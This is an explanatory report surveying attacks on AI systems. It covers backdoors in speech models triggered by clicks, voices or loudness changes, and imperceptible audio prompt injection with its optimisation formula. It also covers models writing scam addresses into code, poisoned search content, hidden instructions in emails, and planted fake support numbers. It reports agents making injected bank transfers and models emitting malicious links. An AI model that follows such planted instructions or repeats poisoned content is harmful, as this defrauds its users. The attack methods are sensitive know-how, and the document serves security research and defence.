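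Researchers used a typewriter click as a backdoor trigger in speech recordings. The click lasted about a fifth of a second and was as loud as the speech. To attack emotion recognition, they added it to 7.5% of the training recordings and labelled those "angry". The model then classified 94% of recordings containing the click as angry. Transcription was harder to attack because a single click affected only the words near it. When they repeated the click throughout the recording, the model replaced the speaker's words with "This is a malicious sentence" 99% of the time. It still accurately transcribed recordings without the click.

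The researchers then repeated the experiment with the poison confined to one part of the model. They also simulated a developer who downloads a poisoned part, freezes it and trains the rest on clean data. The table shows how often the payload appeared.

| Poisoned part | Trained alone on poison: transcription | Trained alone on poison: emotion | Reused in a clean model: transcription | Reused in a clean model: emotion |
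|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0% | 57.1% | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the most dangerous part to download from an untrusted source, because it was the only one that kept the emotion backdoor working well when the rest of the model was clean. With either of the other two parts, the backdoor's success rate was close to 14%, the rate at which an untampered model gave the attacker's answer by mistake. No transcription backdoor survived, presumably because the clean data used to train the new parts never included the attacker's sentence, but did include "angry" as a normal answer.

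Fine-tuning the reused encoder on clean data can remove the emotion backdoor, but only if it retrains enough layers. Fortier and colleagues tested this in the 2025 version of their paper. The payload initially appeared 63.5% of the time in the 2026 revision, but 99.9% of the time in the 2025 version. Retraining the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers reduced the 99.9% rate only to 95%, while retraining all 24 reduced it to 19% without hurting accuracy. Training on a different collection of emotional speech also removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the original kind of recording fell to 21–23%, compared with 61% for an untampered model.

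People who check the data might catch poison this crude. *Going In Style* (2022) notes that volunteers compare recordings with transcripts for crowdsourced collections such as Mozilla's Common Voice. They would easily spot a false transcript, but not clean-label poison, which only adds a trigger sound. The trigger can also be much fainter than the sound of a typewriter. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) mixes quiet synthetic speech into the recordings, but still uses false emotion labels.

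### When the trigger is someone's voice

A click can trigger a backdoor only if someone adds it to the file or plays it near the microphone. Krčo and colleagues removed this requirement by using one person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker uses public recordings of the victim to tamper with the model once, and the backdoor then activates when the victim speaks.

Speech recognisers learn to produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so the attacker first has to train the model to distinguish voices. In the first phase, the model learns to tell 251 speakers apart while its transcription training continues. In the second, the attacker trains it on the victim's speech with false transcripts, mixed with other people's speech and correct transcripts. The attack worked with two minutes of real speech from the victim and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning model.

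The main victim in the tests was the actor Judi Dench. The tampered version of Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, replaced the speaker's words with "I am hacked" in 90% of new recordings of Dench and in 1.7% of recordings of other people. With four other actors as victims, the attack succeeded in 50% to 68% of recordings. It also raised Whisper's share of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer could detect. A tampered Qwen2.5-Omni model with 3 billion parameters was even easier to detect, because it produced the payload for a quarter of the clean recordings in that test.

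Another payload, which is harder to notice in a single transcript, adds or removes a "not", so that "I didn't approve it" becomes "I did approve it". It worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, but in only 13% without the first phase of training, probably because the model has to combine who is speaking with what they say. This payload is easier to notice in testing, though, because the share of wrong words on the same standard test tripled to 19.7%.

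The researchers also trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer when transcribing the victim's speech, which it did for 93% of recordings. They passed some of these transcripts to four AI agents in a simulated bank. Claude Opus made the transfer in 82% of cases and Claude Haiku, which had the lowest rate, in 48%. Across both steps, about 77% of the victim's recordings would lead to a transfer with Opus and 45% with Haiku. The agents were unlikely to recognise the attack because the request was part of the user's own message, but a user who read the transcript first would see the request.

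Fine-tuning on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving an attack success rate of at most 2.3%. It was much less reliable with Qwen2.5-Omni, where training on one clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from 46% to 32%. The backdoor disappeared for both tested victims only when the clean data included their voices, which a developer unaware of the attack would have no reason to include. Disguising voices before transcription also helped, but adding disguised recordings to the poisoned training data raised the success rate again, to between 53% and 99%.

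### Recordings that take over the answer

An attacker can also alter a recording that users will give the model, such as a podcast or an online video, without changing the model itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called AudioHijack. It adjusts the recording until the model's answer includes a sentence chosen by the attacker. If that sentence states that the model will download a file, the model often then downloads it, as though the user had asked.

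The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the recording. The program therefore tries it with 100 different requests and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[L(M(\hat x,c),\,r)\big]+\alpha\,D(\hat x)+\beta\max(\kappa-W,\,0)$$

Here $M(\hat x,c)$ is the model's answer to request $c$ about the altered recording $\hat x$, and $L$ measures how far that answer is from the attacker's sentence $r$. $D$ penalises audible changes. The last term is included because attacks failed when the model gave more attention to the user's request than to the recording. It adds a penalty whenever $W$, the attention given to the recording, falls below $\kappa$.

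The researchers tested 13 open models with requests not used to create the perturbation. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 94% across payloads such as false claims, scam links and refusals to help. The attack was least successful against SpeechGPT, at 15–42%, probably because that model represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves less room for fine adjustments. Three of the models could use tools, and altered recordings made them search the web, download files or email the user's calendar to the attacker, with average success rates of 79–96%.

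Some of these attacks also worked on commercial services. The researchers took recordings that had worked on open models and sent them to three voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Two of the agents had close open counterparts, and scam links appeared in 67% and 52% of their answers. The rate was only 14% for the third, a larger Mistral agent built on a different language model. All three rates would be somewhat lower for recordings that had not first been tested on open models.

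AudioHijack's perturbations work across many requests, but the attacker has to calculate a new one for each recording. This took 32 minutes for a one-minute clip on two graphics cards. The attacker doesn't have to alter the whole recording. In 58% of attempts, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip made one small model respond that it couldn't process the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%.

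Warning the model about such attacks in its prompt made little difference to most payloads, and asking it to check its own answer caught only 28% of them. Chen and colleagues got better results with a detector that compares the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged had been altered. When they changed the attack so that the recording drew less of the model's attention, the detector caught only 69% of altered recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

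### Echoes and slow changes

Masking conceals an attack by hiding a faint sound beneath a louder one. Chen and colleagues didn't use it because earlier research had found that simple filtering removes such perturbations. A system can discard inaudible sounds without making the speech harder to understand.

AudioHijack disguises its changes as room echo instead. A room adds many delayed, quieter copies of each sound, and software can imitate this by convolving a recording with the room's echo pattern, $\delta_0$. AudioHijack splits the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and adjusts the echo pattern separately for each:

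$$\hat x_k=x_k*\delta_k,\qquad D(\hat x)=\|\hat x-x*\delta_0\|_2$$

The penalty $D$ keeps the result close to what the recording would sound like in a real room. The program then smooths the joins between frames and restores the original loudness.

The altered speech scored 3.2 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality where higher is better, compared with 2.2 for the better of two methods that add noise. But the researchers used speech with the natural echo as the reference for their own method, so the echo itself didn't count as a change. They also didn't test the altered speech on human listeners. Someone with the original recording might well notice that the room sounds different, but a user who receives only the altered file would have little reason to be suspicious.

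Slow changes in loudness or pitch can also act as a trigger. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, used them to attack speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices. After poisoning, the model mistakes anyone whose recording has the right pattern for a person the attacker has chosen. The loudness version multiplies the waveform by

$$A(t)=a_{\text{centre}}+a_{\text{range}}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi nt}{T}\right)$$

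where $T$ is the length of the recording and $n=3$, so the volume rises and falls three times. The multiplier ranged from 0.3 to 2.0, a difference of about 16 decibels.

Thirty volunteers judged 97% of the recordings with loudness changes and 91% of those with pitch changes to be natural, compared with 100% of the originals. They may still have heard the changes. A swing of 16 decibels should be easy to hear, but listeners may assume that the speaker moved towards the microphone and away again.

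### From files to loudspeakers

A digital file reaches the model unchanged, but a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort sound played aloud. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of this distortion by playing their recordings through a computer speaker in an ordinary room at conversational volume. The success rate fell from 95–99% to an average of 83% for pitch changes and 81% for loudness changes. Most of the attacks still worked, probably because slow patterns that last for the whole recording are harder to destroy than fine detail.

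A backdoor triggered by the victim's own voice needs no loudspeaker. Krčo and colleagues digitally simulated background noise and echo, and found that the backdoor's success rate for Judi Dench's voice fell from 90% to 81% with noise and 84% with echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced the rate to 53%, though this result varied greatly between training runs.

The other attacks have worked only on digital input. Li and colleagues fed their perturbed recordings straight to the encoder, and Chen and colleagues left phones and smart speakers to future work. Attacks through digital files are still realistic, since people regularly upload recordings or ask an assistant about a video.

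There is much less evidence on speech and music generators than on image and code generators. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little research on the security of text-to-speech, and most of the experiments described here attacked models that transcribe or interpret sound. The two studies that altered a speech generator's input each covered only two systems and relied on automatic measurements. Researchers have also studied the misuse of commercial speech generators. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that users could get five of them to produce harmful speech despite their safeguards.

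All these results come from experiments and demonstrations, not from documented attacks on real users. Fraud with cloned voices is a separate problem, because the fraudster gets the speech they asked for and the harm falls on whoever hears it. A real attack on a transcription model could easily go unrecognised, since someone who finds a missing "not" in a transcript will normally assume the software made a mistake.

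## Scam addresses that models learned in training

A scam address in generated code has already cost a user money, while the attacks on sound have so far worked only in experiments. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on the Solana blockchain. The script sent the private key to the trader's wallet, which gives full control of everything in it, to a scam address. Within 30 minutes, somebody had emptied the wallet of about $2,500.

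*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the conversation from the record that the trader published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless general script for Solana. The scam address appeared only after the trader asked for a script that bought tokens from Pump.fun, a popular and legitimate trading platform. The code had errors, and the trader went back to ChatGPT several times to fix them without questioning the line that asked for the private key. The trader may not have been the only victim. *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that a wallet that probably belonged to the attacker held more than $100,000.

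### A gap for scammers to fill

Pump.fun has no official API (an interface that lets one program give instructions to another). Some honest companies offer unofficial ones, but their customers have to do more of the programming. The customer's computer signs each transaction with the private key and sends the company only the signature, which doesn't reveal the key. The scammers' API was easier to use because it took a single call, which included the private key. Their documentation used almost the same words as the trader's request (buying tokens, Solana, Pump.fun), and they had spread it across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, where many developers look for code.

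The lack of an official API helped the scammers because their pages had few legitimate competitors. If nearly every page that explains how to buy these tokens with a single call is fraudulent, a model has almost no correct examples to learn from. Shan and colleagues found something similar with images, where an attacker only has to outweigh the clean examples of one subject.

However, ChatGPT probably didn't learn this address in training. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" panel, which suggests that ChatGPT found the API through a web search. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, said the scammers had registered the domain only two months earlier. If the trader was using GPT-4o, the model can't have seen the domain in training, because Chen and colleagues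 list October 2023 as the end of its training data, almost a year before the domain was registered. Chen and colleagues use the case, which Yu called "AI poisoning", to introduce a study of addresses stored in models' weights, but it is better evidence of the danger of links fetched from the live web.

### Requests written from scam pages

Chen and colleagues tested how often models write scam addresses without any web search. Their method, Scam2Prompt, has four steps:

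1. The researchers took about 307,000 addresses from two public lists of scam sites, one maintained by the wallet company MetaMask and the other by the security company PhishFort. They kept the 28,570 pages that they could still read.
2. A language model read the visible text of each page and wrote short programming requests related to it. With three models doing this, they collected 265,114 requests.
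3. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 wrote code for these requests, about a million programs in total.
4. A program extracted every web address from the code and sent it to three scam detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. An address counted as malicious if at least one of them flagged it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.9%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Ordinary programming requests would almost certainly produce a lower rate, because every request in the test came from a scam page and the researchers had instructed the models to write requests that would lead a language model to that page.

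Some of the flags may also be wrong. Counting an address as malicious when any one detector flags it catches more scams, but it also adds up the detectors' mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless addresses, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag

$$1-(1-0.01)^3\approx3\%$$

In a repeat of the test with more randomness in the models' answers, the detectors flagged 12–14% of the addresses in the code, so mistakes on this scale would explain only about a fifth of the flags. Most of the flagged domains were already on scam lists, and MetaMask confirmed 62 new ones and added them to its list. But ChainPatrol uses MetaMask's list, which also supplied many of the starting pages, so the detectors aren't a fully independent check.

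### Seven newer models on the hardest requests

The researchers then built a smaller set of requests to test newer models. They started with the 3,150 requests, 1.2% of the total, for which all four earlier models had written a malicious address. Of these, 1,991 mentioned a scam site's address or domain. The researchers kept a random 400 of those and all 1,159 of the others, then removed 182 that weren't really programming tasks. This left 1,377 requests, about half of them related to cryptocurrency. The rest covered subjects such as online shops, investments and travel.

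Seven models released in 2025 wrote malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests. Some refused many of the requests, so the table also shows the rates for the 637 requests that all seven models completed.

| Model | Requests refused by its filter | Malicious address, all 1,377 requests | Malicious address, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
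| GPT-5 | 24 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 18 | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 3 | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 12 | 47.3% | 49.1% |

These percentages don't directly measure how often a programmer will get a scam address, because the researchers chose requests that models fail on. They are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because it refused 40% of the requests. On the shared requests, the difference between it and GPT-5 was not statistically significant. The test included no requests about legitimate services, so it doesn't show how often Gemini's filter would block legitimate work.

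When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the same requests again about two months later, its failure rate fell from 100% to 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. The way the requests were selected could also explain part of the drop, since a request that got into the set through a chance failure won't necessarily fail a second time. The newer models therefore can't be credited with the whole drop from 100% to below 50%, and the four worst of them had hardly improved on GPT-4o's 50%.

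Smaller models did only slightly better. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote malicious addresses for 35% of the requests, and the 12- and 27-billion versions did so for about 41%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model more often failed to finish the task. Asking GPT-4o to break the task into steps, or showing it harmless examples first, made no difference.

### Remembered or guessed?

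Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned scam addresses from their training data. Each of the four models in the first test produced between 3,395 and 3,737 different malicious domains, and all four produced the same 2,029. The researchers attribute this overlap to every developer collecting data from the public web.

Models could produce much of the same overlap by guessing addresses. In the paper's worked example, the prompt is for a script that uses the API of a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name is written like a web domain. The models took that name and added the usual pieces, such as "api" and "v1". The resulting address was on a different domain from the scam page the researchers had started with. Grok's code included a comment that the address was assumed and the user should verify it.

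Only 342 of the 1,377 requests mention a scam site's address or domain, but several of the published examples name a scam brand, such as a fake travel service. Chen and colleagues sort their requests by subject and by mention of a scam address or domain, but not by mention of a scam brand. Someone who asks for code to check in for a flight through the fake travel service has already been fooled, and the model only fails to warn them. The 2024 trader named only a real platform, so the system is much more clearly at fault for the scam address. Testing only requests like the trader's, on models without web access, would give stronger evidence about whether models learned scam addresses in training.

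Models can produce addresses that they never saw in training. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of two small models released in 2025. The group gave them 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 0.61% were known to be malicious and 37% didn't exist. Many prompts asked for things the brand might not have, such as an administrator's dashboard for a postal service's online marketplace. Ordinary questions should therefore lead to fewer invented addresses.

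On 8 March 2026, the models produced addresses on a domain that resembled the name of such a marketplace. An attacker registered the domain 23 days later and put up a fake shop that collected card details. In another case, an attacker registered the domain after 51 days. Both models had finished training before the attackers registered these domains, so they can't have learned them from the scam sites. This also weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that their 62 newly confirmed sites had probably been online for over a year, because the models may have guessed some of those addresses before anybody registered them.

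It is less clear that the attackers got these names from a model. Unit 42 found that one attacker had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, but that doesn't show how the attacker chose the domain. Phishers have long combined brand names with words like "login" or "business". In one case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. If a list of predicted names is long enough, some will match attackers' domains by chance. Unit 42 also gives no example of a victim who reached one of these sites through a model's answer.

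The length of that list is uncertain. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 invented domains that an attacker could register. But in its own breakdown, only about 87,600 of the non-existent addresses had an unregistered main domain, and the rest were made-up pages or subdomains of existing sites. Unless Unit 42 defined its categories differently in the two counts, an attacker could register at most about 87,600 domains.

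### Asking a model where to log in

People who don't program also ask models for addresses. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes how the internet security company Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were the kind an ordinary customer might ask, such as one from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains:

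- 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

The figures don't support Rashid's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because they count distinct domains rather than answers. If a model answered the same question about a bank 100 times, giving the correct domain 98 times and two different wrong ones once each, two-thirds of its domains would be wrong but only 2% of its answers. Netcraft doesn't report how often each domain came up, so the real error rate could be much lower than a third.

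None of the wrong domains was a scam at the time, but an attacker could register one of the unregistered ones and wait for customers. The attacker would have to find out which wrong domains models give repeatedly, as with the invented package names that attackers can register. Models made more mistakes with credit unions and regional banks than with global brands, presumably because fewer web pages mention the smaller institutions' real addresses.

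No comparable public test appears to cover models released in 2026. Even Unit 42's study used small models that were a year old when it came out. Newer models may have memorized more real addresses. Many chatbots also now search the web before answering, which should reduce invented addresses but exposes users to any scam addresses in the search results.

### Did the scammers write for models or for people?

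Netcraft also investigated the fake Solana API from the 2024 case. The scammers had promoted it through blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects. Several GitHub accounts with detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable coding histories shared the same trading bot, which contained the scam address. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. AI developers who train models on GitHub code could then collect the scam address from the projects of people who didn't know it was there.

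Rashid writes that the scammers created these accounts so that developers of AI models would collect them for training. The security company Scam Sniffer made a similar claim about one of the GitHub users. Neither company has published direct evidence of this intent, such as messages between the scammers. A convincing profile and a well-written tutorial would be just as useful for deceiving a human programmer who finds the project through a search engine, and fake documentation deceived people long before coding assistants existed.

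Most of the scam sites behind Chen and colleagues' requests were almost certainly aimed at people. A fake online shop or investment site makes money from visitors, and its operators gain little if a model mentions it in a script. These pages would then have entered training data by accident, which Chen and colleagues call "passive poisoning", rather than through deliberate data poisoning. A user who runs the code loses the same amount of money either way, but scammers who only had people in mind have not yet tried to get past the filters on training data, and could probably get more pages through if they did.

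### Checking every address

Chen and colleagues tried two existing safeguards. The first was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in which a second language model compares requests and answers with a safety policy. Although the researchers added a category for scam addresses to the policy, the system flagged only 8 of the 3,441 malicious programs and none of the requests. This isn't very surprising, because a program that sends data to a scam looks like one that sends data to an honest company, and the address alone seldom shows who owns it.

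The second safeguard was to give GPT-4o web search and tell it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe. This reduced the rate of malicious addresses from 50% to 29%. In some failures the search found nothing useful about the address, and in others the model used the address despite evidence that it was unsafe. Searching for a scam service can also return the scammers' own documentation.

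The researchers therefore recommend a separate check after the model has written its answer. A program extracts every address, looks it up in lists of known scams, and blocks the answer or warns the user if it finds a match. They knew of no commercial model that did this. The check has an advantage over cleaning the training data because an operator can add a new scam to a list within minutes, while removing one address from a trained model's weights is difficult. The check also works whether the model remembered the address, guessed it or found it online.

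Their experiment can't show how well the check would work in practice, because they defined a malicious address as one that the detectors flag. A check using the same detectors would catch all of them by definition. Real scams include addresses that no detector flags yet. Unit 42 points out that a newly registered domain has no bad reputation, and that attackers in its cases put up malicious content within hours of registration. A scammer may also register an address after the model writes it but before somebody runs the code. A second lookup when the program runs would help in that case, but would add some delay.

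Other checks don't depend on a list of known scams. A chatbot could take login addresses for banks from a verified directory instead of generating them. A coding assistant could warn about any domain less than, say, six months old. This would have caught the domain in the 2024 case, but it would also flag many honest new companies. Chen and colleagues note that no legitimate cryptocurrency service asks for a private key, so an assistant could refuse to write code that sends one to any outside address. That would have protected the trader even if the scammers had just registered their domain.

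## Fake links and contact details planted for AI search

A chatbot that searches the web reads pages that nobody has filtered for training, some of them very new. An attacker can reach its users by publishing something the chatbot will find and repeat, such as a forum answer with a false support number for an airline, without having to get the false information into the model's weights. An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions for the chatbot in a page or an email.

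### From a question to an answer with links

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open-source "deep-research agents", programs that run many searches for one question and write a report from the results. A chatbot with search typically follows a shorter version of the same steps:

1. A language model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
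2. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words. Some programs use only the snippets, while others fetch the full pages.
3. The program selects the text that the model will read. One agent simply cuts the combined text off at 1,000 words. Another splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each section of the report.
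4. The model writes an answer from the selected text and adds links to the pages it used.

The attacker can't see the queries, but that matters little if the same page comes up for most of them. To get into the search results, the attacker can post on a site that search engines already rank highly. Text that closely matches what people ask is more likely to be selected from those results. When the model writes the answer, it often has little besides the pages' text to judge which ones are reliable.

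Marketers call writing pages for AI search generative engine optimization, or GEO, by analogy with search engine optimization. It can take very little work. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a technology journalist who published a page on his own website in February 2026 claiming that he was the best in his profession at eating hot dogs. Several major search engines repeated the claim. Presumably no other page covered the subject, so nothing contradicted him. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs.

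### Instructions hidden in an email

In July 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, described an attack on the email summaries in Google's Gemini. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing invisible text, which instructs Gemini to end the summary with a warning that somebody has stolen the reader's password and a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment that a spam filter might catch. Because the warning appears in Google's summary, the reader may think it comes from Google. Google said at the time that it had seen no real attacks of this kind.

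An email provider can remove much of the risk from hidden instructions by deleting invisible text before the model reads the message. This doesn't protect against a false support number in a visible forum post. The post contains no instructions, so even a model that never mistook data for instructions could repeat the false number when a user asked it to find a support number.

### One sentence in a forum thread

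Zhang and colleagues tested how much influence one visible comment can have. They gave the three agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a Comcast contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where anybody can post, mostly Reddit, and some of these pages kept coming up. The researchers gave each page $u$ a recurrence score:

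$$\rho(u)=\frac{\text{number of questions for which the agent retrieves }u}{\text{number of questions on the topic}}$$

One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products, which gives the video a score of 1. An attacker who can add text to such a page doesn't have to guess how users will word their questions.

The researchers' program intercepted the search results and looked for the page that each agent had retrieved most often on the topic. Whenever that page appeared, the program added a sentence of about 13 words to its snippet, so the researchers posted nothing on the real web. In one test, the program added a sentence to a Reddit thread's snippet recommending Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist. The agent's report listed it as "highly recommended" alongside real restaurants and cited the thread as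 its source.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the planted sentence | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the fake, among runs that received the sentence | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the fake, among all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. For Co-STORM, for example,

$$\Pr(\text{named})=\Pr(\text{received})\times\Pr(\text{named}\mid\text{received})=0.606\times0.506\approx0.307$$

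Planting the sentence on three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%, mainly because the agents received the sentence more often.

The success rate also depended on the topic. When the sentence reached them, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies.

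These rates assume that the search engine quotes the planted sentence in its snippet, which an attacker can't control, and that moderators leave the comment up. If half of such comments survived and the search engine quoted one in five of those, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to 3%. In a second experiment, which didn't depend on the snippet, the researchers gave the agents full Reddit threads and added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The fake name appeared in 18–31% of all reports, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

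All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't intercept the searches of commercial agents, so they only counted the sources those agents cited. Sites where anyone can post supplied 12% of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent so far looks like a harder target, though it may read such sites without citing them.

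After a draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper came out, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already planting text there to influence AI answers. The researchers then simulated this with 460 questions adapted from similar forums, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports. The moderators' account is some of the better evidence that people deliberately write for AI systems, although the moderators may have misjudged the posters' motives. Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the problem. The researchers work at Cornell Tech and had research funding from Amazon and Google.

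### False numbers for airlines and banks

Scammers have planted false customer-service numbers in Google's search results for years, as Gizmodo notes. Aurascape (2025), an AI security company, described what it believes is the first real campaign to get such numbers into AI answers. The scammers put false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, and in blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews.

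Dark Sourcery, a campaign that three Israeli researchers reported in September 2026, works similarly. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight may get the number of a call centre that poses as the airline and charges far more than the official fee. Thousands of new posts with such numbers appear every day on government and university websites and on social media. Removing a post doesn't always help, because AI search tools can still read archived copies.

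The scammers write the numbers with emojis and unusual Unicode characters, which both language models and people can read but a spam filter looking for ordinary digits would miss. The researchers regard this as a GEO technique, but it would also help scammers reach people without AI. Putting one number on many respectable sites makes it look well confirmed to a chatbot, but also helps it rise in ordinary search results. Graphika describes scammers who used traditional search optimization and still got a false Apple Pay support number into an AI summary. The scammers behind Dark Sourcery may therefore have written for AI, for people using ordinary search, or for both.

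Scammers targeted 374 brands, but this figure doesn't measure how often chatbots gave out the false phone numbers or how many people called them. The researchers have built a system to detect these attacks and say they are working to close the gap in protection, so they may gain commercially from the attention.

Chatbots also give wrong phone numbers by mistake, without a scammer's involvement. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covers 178 questions about phone numbers, but doesn't separate planted numbers from mistakes. The company is a marketing agency, so it too benefits if companies worry about what chatbots tell their customers.

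Detailed evidence about individual victims is scarce. *Google’s AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action*, from the news digest Particle.news, mentions a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery service, who reportedly lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google had shown. Swiggy offers support only by chat, so there was no genuine number to compete with the false one. The fake Solana API also had no genuine equivalent to compete with.

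### Phishing pages and fake shops

In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to large banks and retailers, wording the questions as customers might. None of the wrong domains in Netcraft's 2025 study was a scam, but this time some links led to working scam sites. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 50) contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link led to a phishing page that imitated Wells Fargo's login page.

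The answers contained 20,706 links, about seven per answer, and 0.28% of the links were malicious. A user clicking at random would reach a malicious page about once in 360 clicks. The actual risk depends on which links people click, and the first one is probably the most tempting.

Netcraft concludes that scammers are exploiting generative engine optimization (GEO). Its data show that AI search tools return phishing pages, but they don't show that anyone wrote those pages for AI. Netcraft writes that AI search sometimes falls for "basic phishing campaigns", which suggests that some of the pages were ordinary ones aimed at people. It doesn't report how often a normal search for the same questions would return the same sites, which would help settle the matter. Netcraft sells services that find and remove phishing sites, and it recommends this kind of monitoring to brands.

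*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September 2026 test by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters. Podqi collected 6,795 answers to shopping questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Le Creuset. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Perplexity also returned the most malicious results in Netcraft's test.

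The two companies' overall rates differ a great deal, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

| | Netcraft | Podqi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How to log in to large banks and retailers | Where to buy a brand, other sellers, regional sites |
| Services | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| What counted | Malicious links, such as phishing pages | Impostor shops, suspected counterfeiters, abandoned domains |
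| Share of answers | 1.7% | about 9% |

Podqi's 9% includes answers in which the chatbot warned the user about the shop. Of all the answers in that 9%, the chatbots recommended the risky shop in 57%, linked to it without comment in 34%, and advised against it in 9%. About one in 20 answers in the whole test therefore recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that mentioned a risky shop.

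Podqi counted abandoned domains, which aren't yet scams, because scammers can take them over later. The chatbots also made up regional shops for brands that had none. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky addresses in 16% of answers. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Podqi's figures combine bad search results, invented addresses and possibly pages written for AI, so they can't show how common each is.

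After the British shoe seller Russell & Bromley stopped operating as an independent retailer, scammers built convincing copies of its website, and some appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority reports that researchers suspect "AI poisoning", but the copies would also attract people who searched for the brand in the usual way.

Most of these tests used questions that researchers had prepared. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) draws instead on 30 days of ChatGPT output monitored by the antivirus company ESET. The output contained links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages. ESET does not report how often such links appeared. Some may have come from users who pasted in a suspicious address and asked whether it was safe.

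### Fewer warning signs than in a list of results

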